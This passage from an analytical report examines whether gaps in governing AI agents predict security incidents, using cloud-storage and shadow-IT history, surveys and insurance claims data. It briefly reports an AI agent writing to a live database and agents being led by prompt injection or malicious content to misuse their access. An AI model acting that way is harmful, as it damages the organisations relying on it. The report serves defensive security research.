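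The adoption figures aren't fully comparable. The earlier survey counted any externally hosted service, including a website or email. The later one asked about cloud backup as a security measure, which leaves out firms that use the cloud only for other purposes. Cloud use in 2025 was therefore probably higher than 74%, and the gap wider. The policy question changed less, from "new digital technologies such as cloud computing" to "cloud computing".

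Large firms came closer to catching up. In the first survey, 71% of them used cloud services and about three-quarters had a policy. Since 62% of those policies covered the cloud, a little under half of large firms had a policy that did so. By 2025, 89% had a policy. If those policies covered the cloud at the average rate, about 63% of large firms had one that did.

A missing policy matters less for very small firms, which make up most of the sample. A bakery with three staff that backs up its accounts online might gain more from two-factor authentication, which asks for a code or device as well as a password, than from a written cloud policy. DSIT found that 47% of businesses required two-factor authentication, up from 40% a year earlier, and that 90% of large businesses did.

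A firm's security policy may also not reflect how well its data is protected. A firm without a policy that created a bucket in May 2023 got the block automatically, while a firm with a thorough policy may still have an open bucket from 2016. So even if policies lagged cloud adoption by a decade, the control that stops leaks may have lagged by much less.

### Breaches at firms that use the cloud

The cloud may have made many firms safer despite this gap. A small firm with a server in its office has to install updates, make backups and protect the machine from theft. Many do this badly, and DSIT found that only 34% of businesses have a policy of applying security updates within 14 days. A large provider takes over most of that work when the firm moves its email and files to the cloud. The firm still decides who can log in and who can read what, which is where Accenture and Capital One went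 wrong.

Survey data seem at first to contradict this. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (2018), 52% of businesses that used cloud computing reported a breach or attack in the past year, against 43% of all businesses. The previous year's edition, the Department for Culture, Media & Sport's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2017* (2017), put cloud use at 59%. If it was still at that level, the rate among firms without cloud services follows from the other two:

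(43 − 0.59 × 52) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 30%

Firm size explains little of this 22-point difference. Of businesses with 10 to 49 staff, 47% reported a breach, and larger businesses are too few to raise the average much. A better explanation is that firms using the cloud do more online in general. Businesses whose staff used their own devices for work also had a high rate, at 49%. The survey counts failed attacks as well as successful ones, so a firm that receives more fraudulent emails reports more breaches wherever it stores its files. The department warned that the survey did not establish whether the breaches were related to the cloud.

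Peer-reviewed research is more favourable to the cloud, though it concerns government bodies. Min-Seok Pang and Hüseyin Tanriverdi (2022), in *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks of Organizations*, followed US federal agencies over several years and found fewer security incidents at those that moved old systems to the cloud. Federal agencies must report incidents by law, so the counts depend less on voluntary disclosure than survey answers do. But agencies choose when to migrate, and those that replace old systems may also improve their security in other ways. Private firms also differ from agencies, which had FedRAMP to vet their providers.

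On this evidence, moving to the cloud probably lowered risk where it replaced badly maintained systems. But the same firms might have had even fewer breaches with better settings, so the evidence does not show that the missing controls were harmless.

### How far agents resemble the cloud

Agents spread through companies in much the same way as cloud storage. Anyone with a payment card could rent storage without asking the IT department, and staff sometimes did. An employee can now build an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio just as easily, and in both cases the product works before anyone has limited its access.

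Broad permissions cause similar damage in cloud systems and AI agents. Capital One's firewall role could read customer records it did not need, just as Replit's agent could write to a live database.

Some agent controls are now optional, as S3's public access block was in 2018. Bedrock's guardrails are one example, and more than half of the Bedrock users in Orca Security's scan had none. Replit moved to a safe default much faster than AWS after its agent's mistake, because it controlled the whole service.

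A safe default is harder to choose for most agents. AWS could block public access because, in its view, most applications do not need it. A purchasing agent needs access to the payment system, so blocking payments by default would make it useless. Limits on amounts or recipients would help, but the right limits depend on each customer's business. Agents also come from many suppliers, and some companies write their own, so no single supplier can protect most of them with one change.

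An agent can also fail when every setting is correct, because prompt injection can make it misuse access that it legitimately has. By contrast, the files in a private storage bucket cannot make the bucket public. Checking settings would have caught most exposed buckets, but it cannot rule out this kind of misuse.

Adoption may also be faster for AI agents than it was for cloud computing. British cloud use rose from 49% to 59% of businesses between the 2016 and 2017 surveys. In Netskope's records, the share of organisations with at least one Claude Code user rose from below 1% to 75% in a year. Faster adoption can keep the level gap wide even when controls arrive sooner. A control that arrives four years late leaves a gap of 40 points if adoption grows by 10 points a year, and a control that arrives one year late leaves the same gap if adoption grows by 40 points a year.

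## Shadow IT: what organisations did not know they were using

In *Shadow IT*, Haag and Eckhardt (2017) define the term as hardware, software or services that people use for work "without explicit approval or even knowledge of the organization". One of their examples is an employee who puts a file on Dropbox instead of applying for the official remote connection.

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) used a narrower definition in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, a review of 107 studies. They count a tool as shadow IT only while the IT department doesn't know about it. If IT staff find out and a department keeps running the tool openly, it becomes business-managed IT. A tool that the IT department knows about but has never approved is therefore shadow IT under Haag and Eckhardt's definition but not under this one.

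### Cisco's counts

Cisco, which makes network equipment, published the best-known early measurements of shadow IT. It sold a service that analysed the traffic on a customer's network and listed the cloud services in use. Cisco compared the number of services it found with the number the customer's IT department had estimated. TechCentral.ie reports that these estimates came from a survey of chief information officers (CIOs).

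| Period | Average estimate by IT | Average found by Cisco | Found ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2014 | – | 575 | – |
| First half of 2015 | 51 | 730 | 14 |
| End of 2015 | 91 | 1,220 | 13 |

Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* describes the 2015 data as records from large companies in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia, with millions of users in total. Cisco rounded the ratio of services counted to services estimated up to 15, said it had been 7 a year earlier, and predicted 20 by the end of 2015, with more than 1,000 services per company. The number of services did pass 1,000, but the ratio fell to 13 because the estimates rose by 78% and the count by only 67%. Cisco's *Shadow IT* (2016) gave the gap as "up to 25 times", presumably the figure for its most extreme customers.

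The average number of services missing from CIOs' estimates rose from 679 to 1,129, although the estimates became slightly more accurate in proportion.

Cisco's dates also conflict. Cisco's *The Shadow IT Dilemma* attributes the 1,220 figure to data that ended in July 2015, which would leave no time for the growth from 730. The figure more likely dates from the end of 2015, because Channel Insider's *Businesses Underestimate Shadow IT, Cisco Warns* gives 575 for late 2014, and a rise from 575 to 1,220 matches the 112% growth Cisco reported for the year.

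A bigger problem is that the two numbers probably measure different things. According to Channel Insider, CIOs estimated the services their companies used for business, such as Salesforce or a payroll provider. Network traffic also includes services that one employee opened once, and Cisco did not publish a minimum level of use for counting a service. The 1,220 services it counted included an average of 71 financial services, including banking applications, so some of the traffic may have come from staff checking their own bank accounts.

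The average customer used 44 services that Cisco rated high-risk, less than 4% of the total. *Shadow IT* (Silic and Back, 2014) examined the unapproved software recorded in an organisation's database. The most used kinds included utility tools and apps for handling content, which are mostly mundane.

Cisco announced the 1,220 figure in *You Can't Manage What You Can't See* (2016), a press release launching a product for finding such services, so it had a clear interest in a large number. Its customers had also chosen to pay for a search, so they may have had more to find than other companies. Even so, CIOs probably did underestimate how many services their companies used. If only one in ten of the 1,220 services mattered to the business, the company would still have had 122, more than the 91 its IT department expected.

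Academic papers repeated the claim that CIOs underestimate shadow IT but did not test it. Haag and Eckhardt put its true extent at ten times what CIOs suspect, and Klotz and colleagues also wrote that CIOs vastly underestimate it. Both papers cite the same 2015 magazine article, which probably drew on Cisco's figures.

### Why staff went around approval

Researchers have studied the causes of shadow IT more carefully than its size. Of the studies that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 41% mentioned shortcomings in the official systems, and 41% mentioned a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business, such as IT staff who didn't understand the work. Slow IT departments came up in 21% of the studies. They took a long time to answer requests and put purchases through lengthy procurement, and some demanded extensive documentation even for a small pilot. These percentages count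 the studies that mentioned each cause. Most of the studies were interviews or case studies, so they cannot be used to estimate how many employees each cause affects.

Some people use shadow IT for reasons other than avoiding an obstacle. Haag and Eckhardt point out that an employee may join a WhatsApp group for work because colleagues expect it. Others don't know the rules. In one study in the review, 80% of the employees who broke IT standards did not realise it.

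*Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a 2025 review of 67 studies, found that staff first used unapproved tools for convenience, then to keep the business running during the pandemic, and later to improve how they worked.

Shadow IT often helped the business. Of the studies that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, a third mentioned higher productivity and a quarter mentioned innovation. At one company, sales representatives and engineers managed orders on a web platform that employees had built themselves for construction drawings, order scheduling and calculations. A third of the studies also mentioned security or privacy risks. When researchers interviewed ten IT managers and ten business managers about cloud services, all the IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the business managers did.

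### Bans, training and approved substitutes

Many companies responded by banning unapproved tools, but the evidence that bans work is weak. Haag and Eckhardt hypothesised that bans would backfire, because employees already hindered by the official tools would be hindered further and might hide the unapproved ones they used. They left this for others to test. Cisco found unapproved services even at companies that blocked internet traffic. Klotz and colleagues concluded that a complete ban makes sense only for critical processes or highly regulated businesses.

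Shadow IT can persist even when an organisation uses several controls at once. *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) is a Dutch case study of a professional services firm with more than 5,000 employees. The firm had a written policy, an app store of approved software, a blocklist, managed phones and security training for new staff. A survey of 450 employees still found unapproved cloud services, self-installed programs, home-made tools and personal devices across departments and ranks. The study had no figures from before the controls, so the firm might have had far more shadow IT without them.

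Van Acken and colleagues also interviewed 32 employees. Many knew of significant risks but did not always act on that knowledge, which suggests that training alone achieves little.

Approved substitutes address the cause of shadow IT that researchers mention most, which is that official systems don't meet people's needs. Klotz and colleagues expect shadow IT to fall when official systems meet those needs, but they also report contrary evidence that people who used a shadow system found the official one just as useful as other people did. Improving the official system would probably not have brought those users back to it.

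The case for faster approval is mainly inference. Slow IT departments are listed among the causes of shadow IT, but the general measures Klotz and colleagues list are policies, training, better systems and monitoring. Haag and Eckhardt suggest that researchers evaluate separate digital units that respond faster.

More is known about what companies do after they find a shadow system. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) covers the histories of 27 such systems at organisations based in Germany and Switzerland. The organisations replaced 11 of them, left eight with the department that had built them, moved four to the IT department and closed four without a replacement. In 23 of the 27 cases, then, the organisation decided it still needed a system for the job. However, interviewees chose cases they considered important and may have left out trivial tools that somebody switched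 off. *A multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology* (Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden, 2017) reports that three companies rebuilt the systems they had found, or moved some of the work to IT, in 62% of cases.

### Gartner's forecast for 2020

The most quoted prediction about the harm from shadow IT came from the research and advisory firm Gartner, which expected that by 2020 one in three "successful attacks experienced by enterprises" would "be on their shadow IT resources" (CIO, *Gartner's top 10 security predictions*, 2016). IT Brief's *Shadow IT* (2017) traces the prediction to a Gartner report of December 2015, and the analyst Earl Perkins presented it at a conference in June 2016. Perkins reasoned that business units were adopting technology that security teams had not vetted, and that much of it was new and still had vulnerabilities. His reasoning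 explains why the risk might grow but doesn't support the specific figure of one in three.

Others soon changed the claim. Gartner had forecast which systems would be attacked, but the title of Cisco's *Gartner Report Says Shadow IT Will Result in 1/3 of Security Breaches* makes this a forecast of what would cause breaches. If an attacker took over an unapproved test server that held no data, the attack would count only under Gartner's wording.

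Cisco's post also says that over 98% of the cloud services at large companies were shadow IT. If so, a third of attacks would be a low share for shadow IT, because the few approved systems would receive the other two-thirds. This comparison is rough, since companies also have servers and laptops that are not cloud services. But the forecast cannot show that unapproved tools are riskier without an estimate of their share of a company's technology.

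Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether Gartner's shadow IT forecast for 2020 came true. Measuring it would have required a sample of companies to list their successful attacks that year and record whether each target had approval at the time. The forecast covered all the attacks companies experienced, including those nobody noticed, and a security team is most likely to miss an attack on a system it doesn't know exists. Gartner's forecast for internet-connected devices, from the same set, covered "identified" attacks, which companies can count.

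Suppose Gartner was right, and 33 of 100 successful attacks hit shadow IT. If security teams notice 80% of attacks on approved systems and 30% of attacks on shadow IT, their records will show:

approved systems: 67 × 0.8 = 53.6

shadow IT: 33 × 0.3 = 9.9

recorded share on shadow IT: 9.9 ÷ 63.5 ≈ 16%

A study based on those records would wrongly conclude that Gartner's forecast was twice the true figure. IBM's later figures for shadow AI incidents don't test the forecast either, because they cover a different technology and count organisations instead of attacks. The forecast remains untested, so writers should not cite it as a finding.

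### How discovery changes the count

A company that searches better reports more unapproved tools, even if staff use as many as before. Suppose employees use 100 unapproved tools, and the company scans its network, finds 60 of them and approves 25 of those. That leaves 35 unapproved tools it knows about and 40 it has not found.

| | Before the scan | After the scan | After the approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
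| Tools in use | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Without approval | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Unknown to the IT department | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Found so far | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The company's security has improved, and its staff use the same 100 tools throughout. But a report of "unapproved tools found" would show a jump from 0 to 60. Over time, the number found depends on both use and the reach of the search:

tools found = tools in use × share of tools that the search can find

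Cisco's average count grew by a factor of 2.12 in a year, from 575 to 1,220 services. If its software recognised 50% of services in the first count and 75% in the second, the wider coverage would account for a factor of 1.5, and use would have grown by only 41%. Cisco did not publish its coverage, so the true growth could be anything from slight to the full 112%.

Current reports of unknown AI agents have the same weakness, because they depend on whether and how often firms look. In Token Security's survey, 82% of firms had discovered such agents, half of them more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance contrasts the 82% with the 68% who were highly confident in their visibility. At least half of all respondents must have given both answers (68 + 82 − 100), but the answers are compatible, because a firm that searches often has reason to be confident and is also more likely to find unknown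 agents. The 18% who found none may include firms with no hidden agents and firms that never looked.

The survey's figures on where unknown agents turn up are also hard to interpret. The most common locations were internal automation or scripting environments, at 51%, and AI model platforms, at 47%. These locations may have the most hidden agents, or security teams may search them most often.

Some of the unknown agents may also have been approved once, then forgotten and left running after a project ended. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, and that 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. The 82% is a poor estimate of how many firms have staff launching agents without permission, but it suggests that many inventories are incomplete.

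Employee surveys, such as the official ones on workers' AI use, don't depend on what a security team can find, but employees may not know which tools are approved. Security teams can improve their own counts by sorting agents by creation date instead of discovery date.

Suppose a company finds 20 unapproved agents in January. In July it searches more widely and finds 60 others, so the total appears to have quadrupled to 80. If 45 of the 60 date from before January, the company had at least 65 unapproved agents in January, and the increase is at most 15, or 23%. Agents that staff created and deleted between the two searches would not appear in either total. A company that finds many short-lived agents would need to search more often, or log every agent launched, to tell whether unapproved use was growing.

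## What a governance gap predicts about incidents

A company that searches thoroughly for its agents is also likely to notice more of what goes wrong with them, so its records may show more incidents than those of a careless competitor. That makes it hard to tell whether firms with a wide governance gap have more incidents than similar firms with a narrow one. A researcher would need data on the controls and incidents of the same firms, and would have to know which came first. Most evidence on agents does not include all of this information.

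| Evidence | What it counts | Likely error | Link between governance and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee's polls | Managers' reports of agent incidents and controls | Too many incidents, because the first poll included suspicions | By industry only |
| Other industry surveys | Similar reports, with varying definitions | Probably too many incidents for firms in general | In a few surveys, such as VentureBeat's |
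| DSIT's breaches survey | Breaches of all kinds in a random sample of businesses | Too few, because it misses unnoticed breaches | By company size, and not for agents |
| IBM's breach studies | Controls and costs at breached organisations | Unclear, because firms without a breach are missing | Only among breached organisations |
| Technical records | Agents and settings on customers' systems | Too few agents, because each scan covers only some systems | None, because the scans do not count incidents |
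| Replit, Drift and LiteLLM | The course of three incidents | Not typical, because they are unusually well documented | Shows how a control could have helped, but not how often |
| Cloud computing and shadow IT | Delays and hidden use of older technology | Agents may behave differently | One study of US federal agencies |

Combining the sources does not cancel these errors. Gravitee's figure of 88% of firms with incidents describes large firms, while DSIT's figure of 24% of businesses with AI security practices describes mostly tiny ones, so the alarming contrast between them is misleading.

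### A model of expected incidents

A simple model shows what a governance gap should do in theory. Suppose a company runs N agents and has reviewed a share g of them. Reviewed agents have an incident rate of r1 (expected incidents per agent per month) and unreviewed agents have a rate of r2. Then:

expected incidents per month = N × (g × r1 + (1 − g) × r2)

With invented rates of 1% for reviewed agents and 3% for unreviewed ones, the model gives:

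| | Agents | Share reviewed | Expected incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 15% | 40 × (0.0015 + 0.0255) = 1.08 |
| More reviews | 40 | 60% | 40 × (0.006 + 0.012) = 0.72 |
| More reviews and twice as many agents | 80 | 60% | 80 × (0.006 + 0.012) = 1.44 |

Quadrupling the share of agents that are reviewed cuts incidents by a third, but doubling the number of agents more than reverses the gain. The company's governance has improved and each agent is safer on average, yet the security team handles more incidents than before. This result does not depend much on the invented rates, because doubling the number of agents outweighs the extra reviews unless unreviewed agents have more than 21 times as many incidents per agent as reviewed ones.

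Gravitee's polls suggest that many firms are in a worse position than this imaginary company. In the figures from DIGIT, the monitored share of agents rose by only one percentage point between April and November 2026, while many firms added agents quickly. If monitoring lowered the incident rate from 3% to 1%, that extra point would cut incidents per agent by about 1%. A firm that increased its number of agents by more than about 1% would therefore expect more incidents in total.

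Most surveys ask only whether a firm had any incident, which hides the effect of governance further. If incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−12 × expected incidents per month). Compare two small companies at the same invented rates:

10 agents, all reviewed: 1 − e^(−12 × 0.10) ≈ 70%

2 agents, none reviewed: 1 − e^(−12 × 0.06) ≈ 51%

The company with perfect governance is more likely to report an incident. With 40 agents, its chance of reporting one is 99% even if it has reviewed all of them, so asking only whether a company had an incident would hardly distinguish the best-run large firms from the worst.

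The model also assumes that reviewed and unreviewed agents do the same kind of work, but security teams often review the most dangerous agents first. Suppose a review cuts a payment agent's incident rate from 4% to 2%, while an unreviewed message-sorting agent has a rate of 0.5%. The reviewed agent still has four times the incident rate of the unreviewed one, even though the review worked.

### Why better-protected firms can report more incidents

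Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both things a researcher is comparing. Company size is an example in DSIT's breaches survey, where a micro business has up to nine employees and a large one has at least 250.

| Size of business | Identified a breach or attack | Victim of cyber crime | Has a formal incident plan | Reviews immediate suppliers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 42% | 17% | 21% | 12% |
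| Small | 46% | 24% | – | 22% |
| Medium | 65% | 41% | 57% | 30% |
| Large | 69% | 48% | 76% | 48% |

Large businesses report more breaches than smaller ones, even though they have more controls, such as incident plans. They also have more staff who can receive a fraudulent email, more systems to attack and more money to steal, which explains the higher number of breaches.

A control can reduce breaches at firms of every size and still appear harmful in the total. Take 100 micro businesses and 100 large ones with DSIT's rates for breaches and incident plans, and suppose that a plan lowers the chance of a breach by 10 percentage points at any firm:

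| | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 micro businesses | 21 firms, 34% breached | 79 firms, 44% breached |
| 100 large businesses | 76 firms, 67% breached | 24 firms, 77% breached |
| All 200 | 97 firms, 60% breached | 103 firms, 52% breached |

Overall, firms with a plan have more breaches, because most of them are large.

Detection bias occurs when organisations with better monitoring report more incidents because they notice more. DSIT's survey leaves out breaches that businesses missed or did not mention. It recorded breaches at 69% of large businesses and 42% of micro businesses, but the true rate could be 75% for both if 92% of the large businesses that had a breach identified and mentioned one, compared with 56% of the micro businesses. DSIT's figures cannot show how much of the difference comes from detection and how much from size.

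Surveys of agents have the same problems. In VentureBeat's survey, larger firms had more agent incidents and near misses than smaller ones (63% against 49%) and were less likely to isolate their riskiest agents from other systems (20% against 35%). Their higher rate could come from weaker isolation, more agents or better detection. It could also be chance, since the 14-point difference is smaller than the margin of error of about 20 points for random samples of those sizes.

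Financial firms in Gravitee's November poll had comparatively strong controls but the highest incident rate of any industry, at 66%. This pattern predates AI agents. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, notes that financial firms invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks because attackers target them more.

Confidence is an even less reliable guide to incidents. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) covers a survey of 2,551 leaders at organisations with at least 2,500 employees, conducted for RSA, which sells identity security software. Among those who were extremely confident that they could find every agent, 49% reported an agent-related incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests either that firms invested after an incident and now feel surer, or that their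 confidence exceeds their control. Detection bias is a third possibility, since a firm that can find all its agents is more likely to notice when one misbehaves. The number of agents may also contribute, because the incident rate rose with it and firms with many agents may be more confident from experience.

A survey for Harness, which sells software development tools, found almost no relationship between confidence in agent security and security events (Kelly, 2026, *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering*). Of the 75% of respondents who were confident that their agents were secure, 88% had an agent-related security event, compared with 87% of all respondents. The rate among the rest must have been about 84%. The survey also found that 77% were confident that they had a complete inventory of their agents and AI tools, but only 44% could verify it.

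Incidents can also lead to better governance, which reverses the expected relationship. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detection and recovery, each organisation's products covered.

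| | 2018, before the attacks | 2022, after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.54 functions | 2.42 functions |
| Not attacked | 1.51 functions | 1.93 functions |

Data from 2022 alone would show that the attacked organisations had broader security. The same may become true of agent security. VentureBeat found that 52.6% of firms with a confirmed agent incident planned to buy or replace agent security tools within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of firms with no incident.

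### The case that the gap predicts incidents

The Replit case showed that broad access makes an agent's mistakes more damaging. If firms with poor governance have more agents with broad access, they should have more incidents, and several studies comparing firms with and without particular controls support this.

The largest difference in incident rates comes from Teleport (2026), which sells access control software. It commissioned interviews with 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Of the organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% had an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access required for the task. In Teleport's summary, *2026 Research*, Pitts (2026) concludes that limiting access can reduce incident rates "by up to 4.5x".

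The interviews cannot establish cause, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The two rates combine to give the overall 59% only if about 145 organisations had AI with excessive access and about 60 did not, so the 17% represents roughly ten of those 60. In random samples, the margin of error for the 59-percentage-point difference would be about 12 points.

Hindsight could account for part of the link between broad access and incidents, since a manager whose AI has just deleted something is more likely to decide that it had too much access. But hindsight would have to be very common to explain the whole link. About 50 of the 85 organisations without an incident had limited their AI's access. If access made no difference, the same proportion of the 120 or so with an incident, about 71, would have limited it too. Only ten said they had, so about 60 leaders would have had to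 change their description after the incident.

Differences in how much AI the organisations used are a more serious problem. Some were still evaluating agents, and an organisation that barely uses AI has few incidents and little access to limit. The outcome is also broad, because it includes suspected incidents, reported by 24% of respondents, as well as confirmed ones, reported by 35%. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of AI covered compliance automation and ChatOps (running IT systems through chat) as well as agents.

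VentureBeat's survey found a smaller difference for a similar control. At firms where some agents shared logins, 63.5% (47 of 74) had an incident or near miss, compared with 40.9% (9 of 22) of firms where every agent had its own identity. VentureBeat writes that the difference "suggests significance", but the evidence is weaker than that, because the margin of error would be about 23 points even for random samples, the same size as the difference. The result also fits the idea that smaller firms, which have fewer agents, can more easily give each one an identity.

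The most careful study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, covers ordinary cyber security. It uses an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021. The law required firms to answer, and 2,020 of the 2,500 sampled at random did. The survey listed 20 controls and asked whether the firm had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more controls reported more attacks.

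To deal with this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many controls a firm has but should not affect attacks in any other way. They chose whether a firm had fully implemented government security guidance issued in June 2017, well before the attacks in question. Among the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, the averages were:

| | Controls, out of 20 | Handled an attack |
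|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented the guidance (384 firms) | 15.8 | 42% |
| Partly or not at all (609 firms) | 14.7 | 49% |

The basic calculation divides the difference in attacks by the difference in controls:

(42 − 49) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6.4 percentage points per extra control

Gandal and colleagues also adjusted for size, industry and use of online services. For large firms that used cloud services, they estimated that having 18 controls instead of 13 lowered the chance of an attack from 81% to 58%, or 4.6 percentage points per control. For the riskiest firms, adopting all six of the most basic controls lowered the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

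These estimates attribute the whole difference to the listed controls. If firms that follow government guidance are also more careful in ways the survey did not cover, the controls help less than estimated. But the survey counted failed attacks that a firm had to handle, and firms with more controls probably notice more of those, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, reached a similar conclusion from earlier research. Simple comparisons can make security spending and software updates look harmful, but security measures are important in explaining compromises once researchers account for how exposed a firm is and how much attackers target it.

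### Insurers' evidence on controls

An insurance claim is better evidence of harm than a survey answer because it usually involves a real loss that somebody has to document. Marsh, a large insurance broker, matches its clients' answers about their controls with their later claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that in Marsh's 2023 study, firms that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were 5.58 times less likely to file a claim. The corresponding ratio was 2.92 for managing privileged access (control of the most powerful logins) and 1.44 for multi-factor authentication, the lowest of the controls tested.

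Of these controls, privileged access management is the closest to limiting an agent's credentials. But Marsh examined each control separately, so a firm with good defences throughout would make every control look effective.

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly practised their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Drills train staff to respond to a breach, so they can prevent one only indirectly. Marsh thinks planning encourages good habits and better controls, but careful firms may simply hold more drills.

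| Study | Groups compared | Outcome | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | AI with excessive access and AI with only the access it needs | Confirmed or suspected AI incident | 76% and 17% | 4.5 |
| VentureBeat | Some shared agent logins and none | Agent incident or near miss | 64% and 41% | 1.6 |
| Gandal and colleagues | Riskiest firms without and with six basic controls | Cyber attack the firm had to handle | 80% and 42% | 1.9 |
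| Marsh, 2023 | Without and with privileged access management | Cyber insurance claim | – | 2.9 |
| Marsh, 2025 | Without and with regular drills | Material cyber event | 13% lower with drills | 1.1 |

IBM's figures for breached organisations gave a ratio between 1.7 and 7.7, depending on what counted as an access control. Every ratio is in the expected direction, but the table's two ratios for AI incidents come from small surveys, and the larger of the two comes from a company that sells the control it found effective.

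Claims data also show that as a control becomes common, having it stops distinguishing good firms from bad ones. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of Marsh's organisations with software to detect attacks on laptops and servers rose from 82% to 91% in two years, and the share with a deadline for fixing critical weaknesses rose from 53% to 89%. Among firms that already had the detection software, each extra 25 percentage points of laptops and workstations covered was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. For agents, the equivalent measure would be the share of agents a control covers, which is more informative than whether the firm has the control.

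### The case that the gap predicts little

Attackers may not need AI agents to cause losses. *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), from the cyber insurer Resilience, reports no incurred losses in the first half of 2026 from methods specific to AI, such as prompt injection or misuse of agents. Phishing, social engineering (tricking people) and fraudulent transfers caused 85.3% of the losses. Resilience also found that AI makes older kinds of fraud more convincing, but reviewing a company's own agents would not stop a criminal from using AI to imitate its chief executive's voice.

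Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports similar evidence from another cyber insurer, At-Bay. Attackers got in through remote access services in 87% of its ransomware claims in 2025. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) adds that 14% of all claims came through customers' vendors and clients, with no security failure in the insured firm's own systems. A company that reviews none of its agents could still be more likely to suffer a loss through an old remote access device than through an agent.

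Incidents reported in surveys also appear far more common than insured losses. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives a 2025 claims rate of 1.54% at the insurer Coalition, for cyber incidents of every kind. In VentureBeat's survey, 18% of firms had a confirmed agent incident, almost 12 times that rate. The two groups of firms differ, but most agent incidents in surveys probably cost too little to claim for.

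However, insurers' figures can miss losses involving AI agents. Resilience's figure of zero covers only losses from AI-specific methods, so it might classify the use of a stolen agent token as ordinary credential theft. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) also draws only on mid-size to large clients, whose revenue averages $2.04 billion.

Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI-driven claims, and that many such losses fall under cyber or product liability cover. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large grey area in which AI's involvement is difficult or impossible to prove. Insurers also have little reason under their policies to label AI losses separately. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings* that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, read insurers'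 regulatory filings and found that most take no position on AI losses.

The zero makes it unlikely that agent failures were already a leading cause of large, clearly identifiable losses at Resilience's clients in early 2026, but it does not show that agents cause no losses.

Review may also be a formality. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) covers a survey of 501 American IT and security leaders for IRONSCALES, which sells email security software. Security teams led the approval of agents at only 6% of the firms that used them. A department head who approves an agent may be judging whether it saves money. 77% of leaders said that an agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% had a confirmed case. Comparing incident rates by who approves the agents would be difficult, because security teams led approval at only about 29 firms.

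Some reviews do affect deployment, since about two-thirds of EMA's respondents had seen one delay or stop an agent. A more common weakness may be that reviews happen too late. In Zorz's article, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. A review after launch can still limit an agent's access, but it cannot prevent damage the agent has already done.

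Finally, many agents can do little harm, so the share of agents reviewed can be a poor guide to risk. Suppose a company has 36 agents that only sort messages, with an incident rate of 0.1% a month, and four that can make payments, with a rate of 10%. If a review halves an agent's rate, the company can expect to prevent:

reviewing the four payment agents (10% of all agents): 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 incidents a month

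reviewing the 36 sorting agents (90% of all agents): 36 × 0.0005 = 0.018 incidents a month

The company that reviews 10% of its agents prevents 11 times as many incidents as the one that reviews 90%, although the first company would rank far lower in a survey.

The evidence for and against a link between the governance gap and incidents partly concerns different controls. Studies that find fewer incidents at well-governed firms mostly measure limits on access, secure settings and how thoroughly firms apply them. The best-known figures on the governance gap measure approval and written policies, and hardly any study links those to incidents. A gap in access limits probably predicts incidents, especially for agents that can change data or spend money. A gap in approval predicts them only to the extent that approval leads someone to restrict the agent. Zorz reports that about a quarter of respondents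 named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the smallest share for any control.

### A forecast that falls due in February 2027

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), an article contributed to VentureBeat, reports that 97% of them expected a "material AI-agent-driven security or fraud incident" in the following year. Nobody can check the forecast until February 2027, and Arkose benefits if companies take it seriously.

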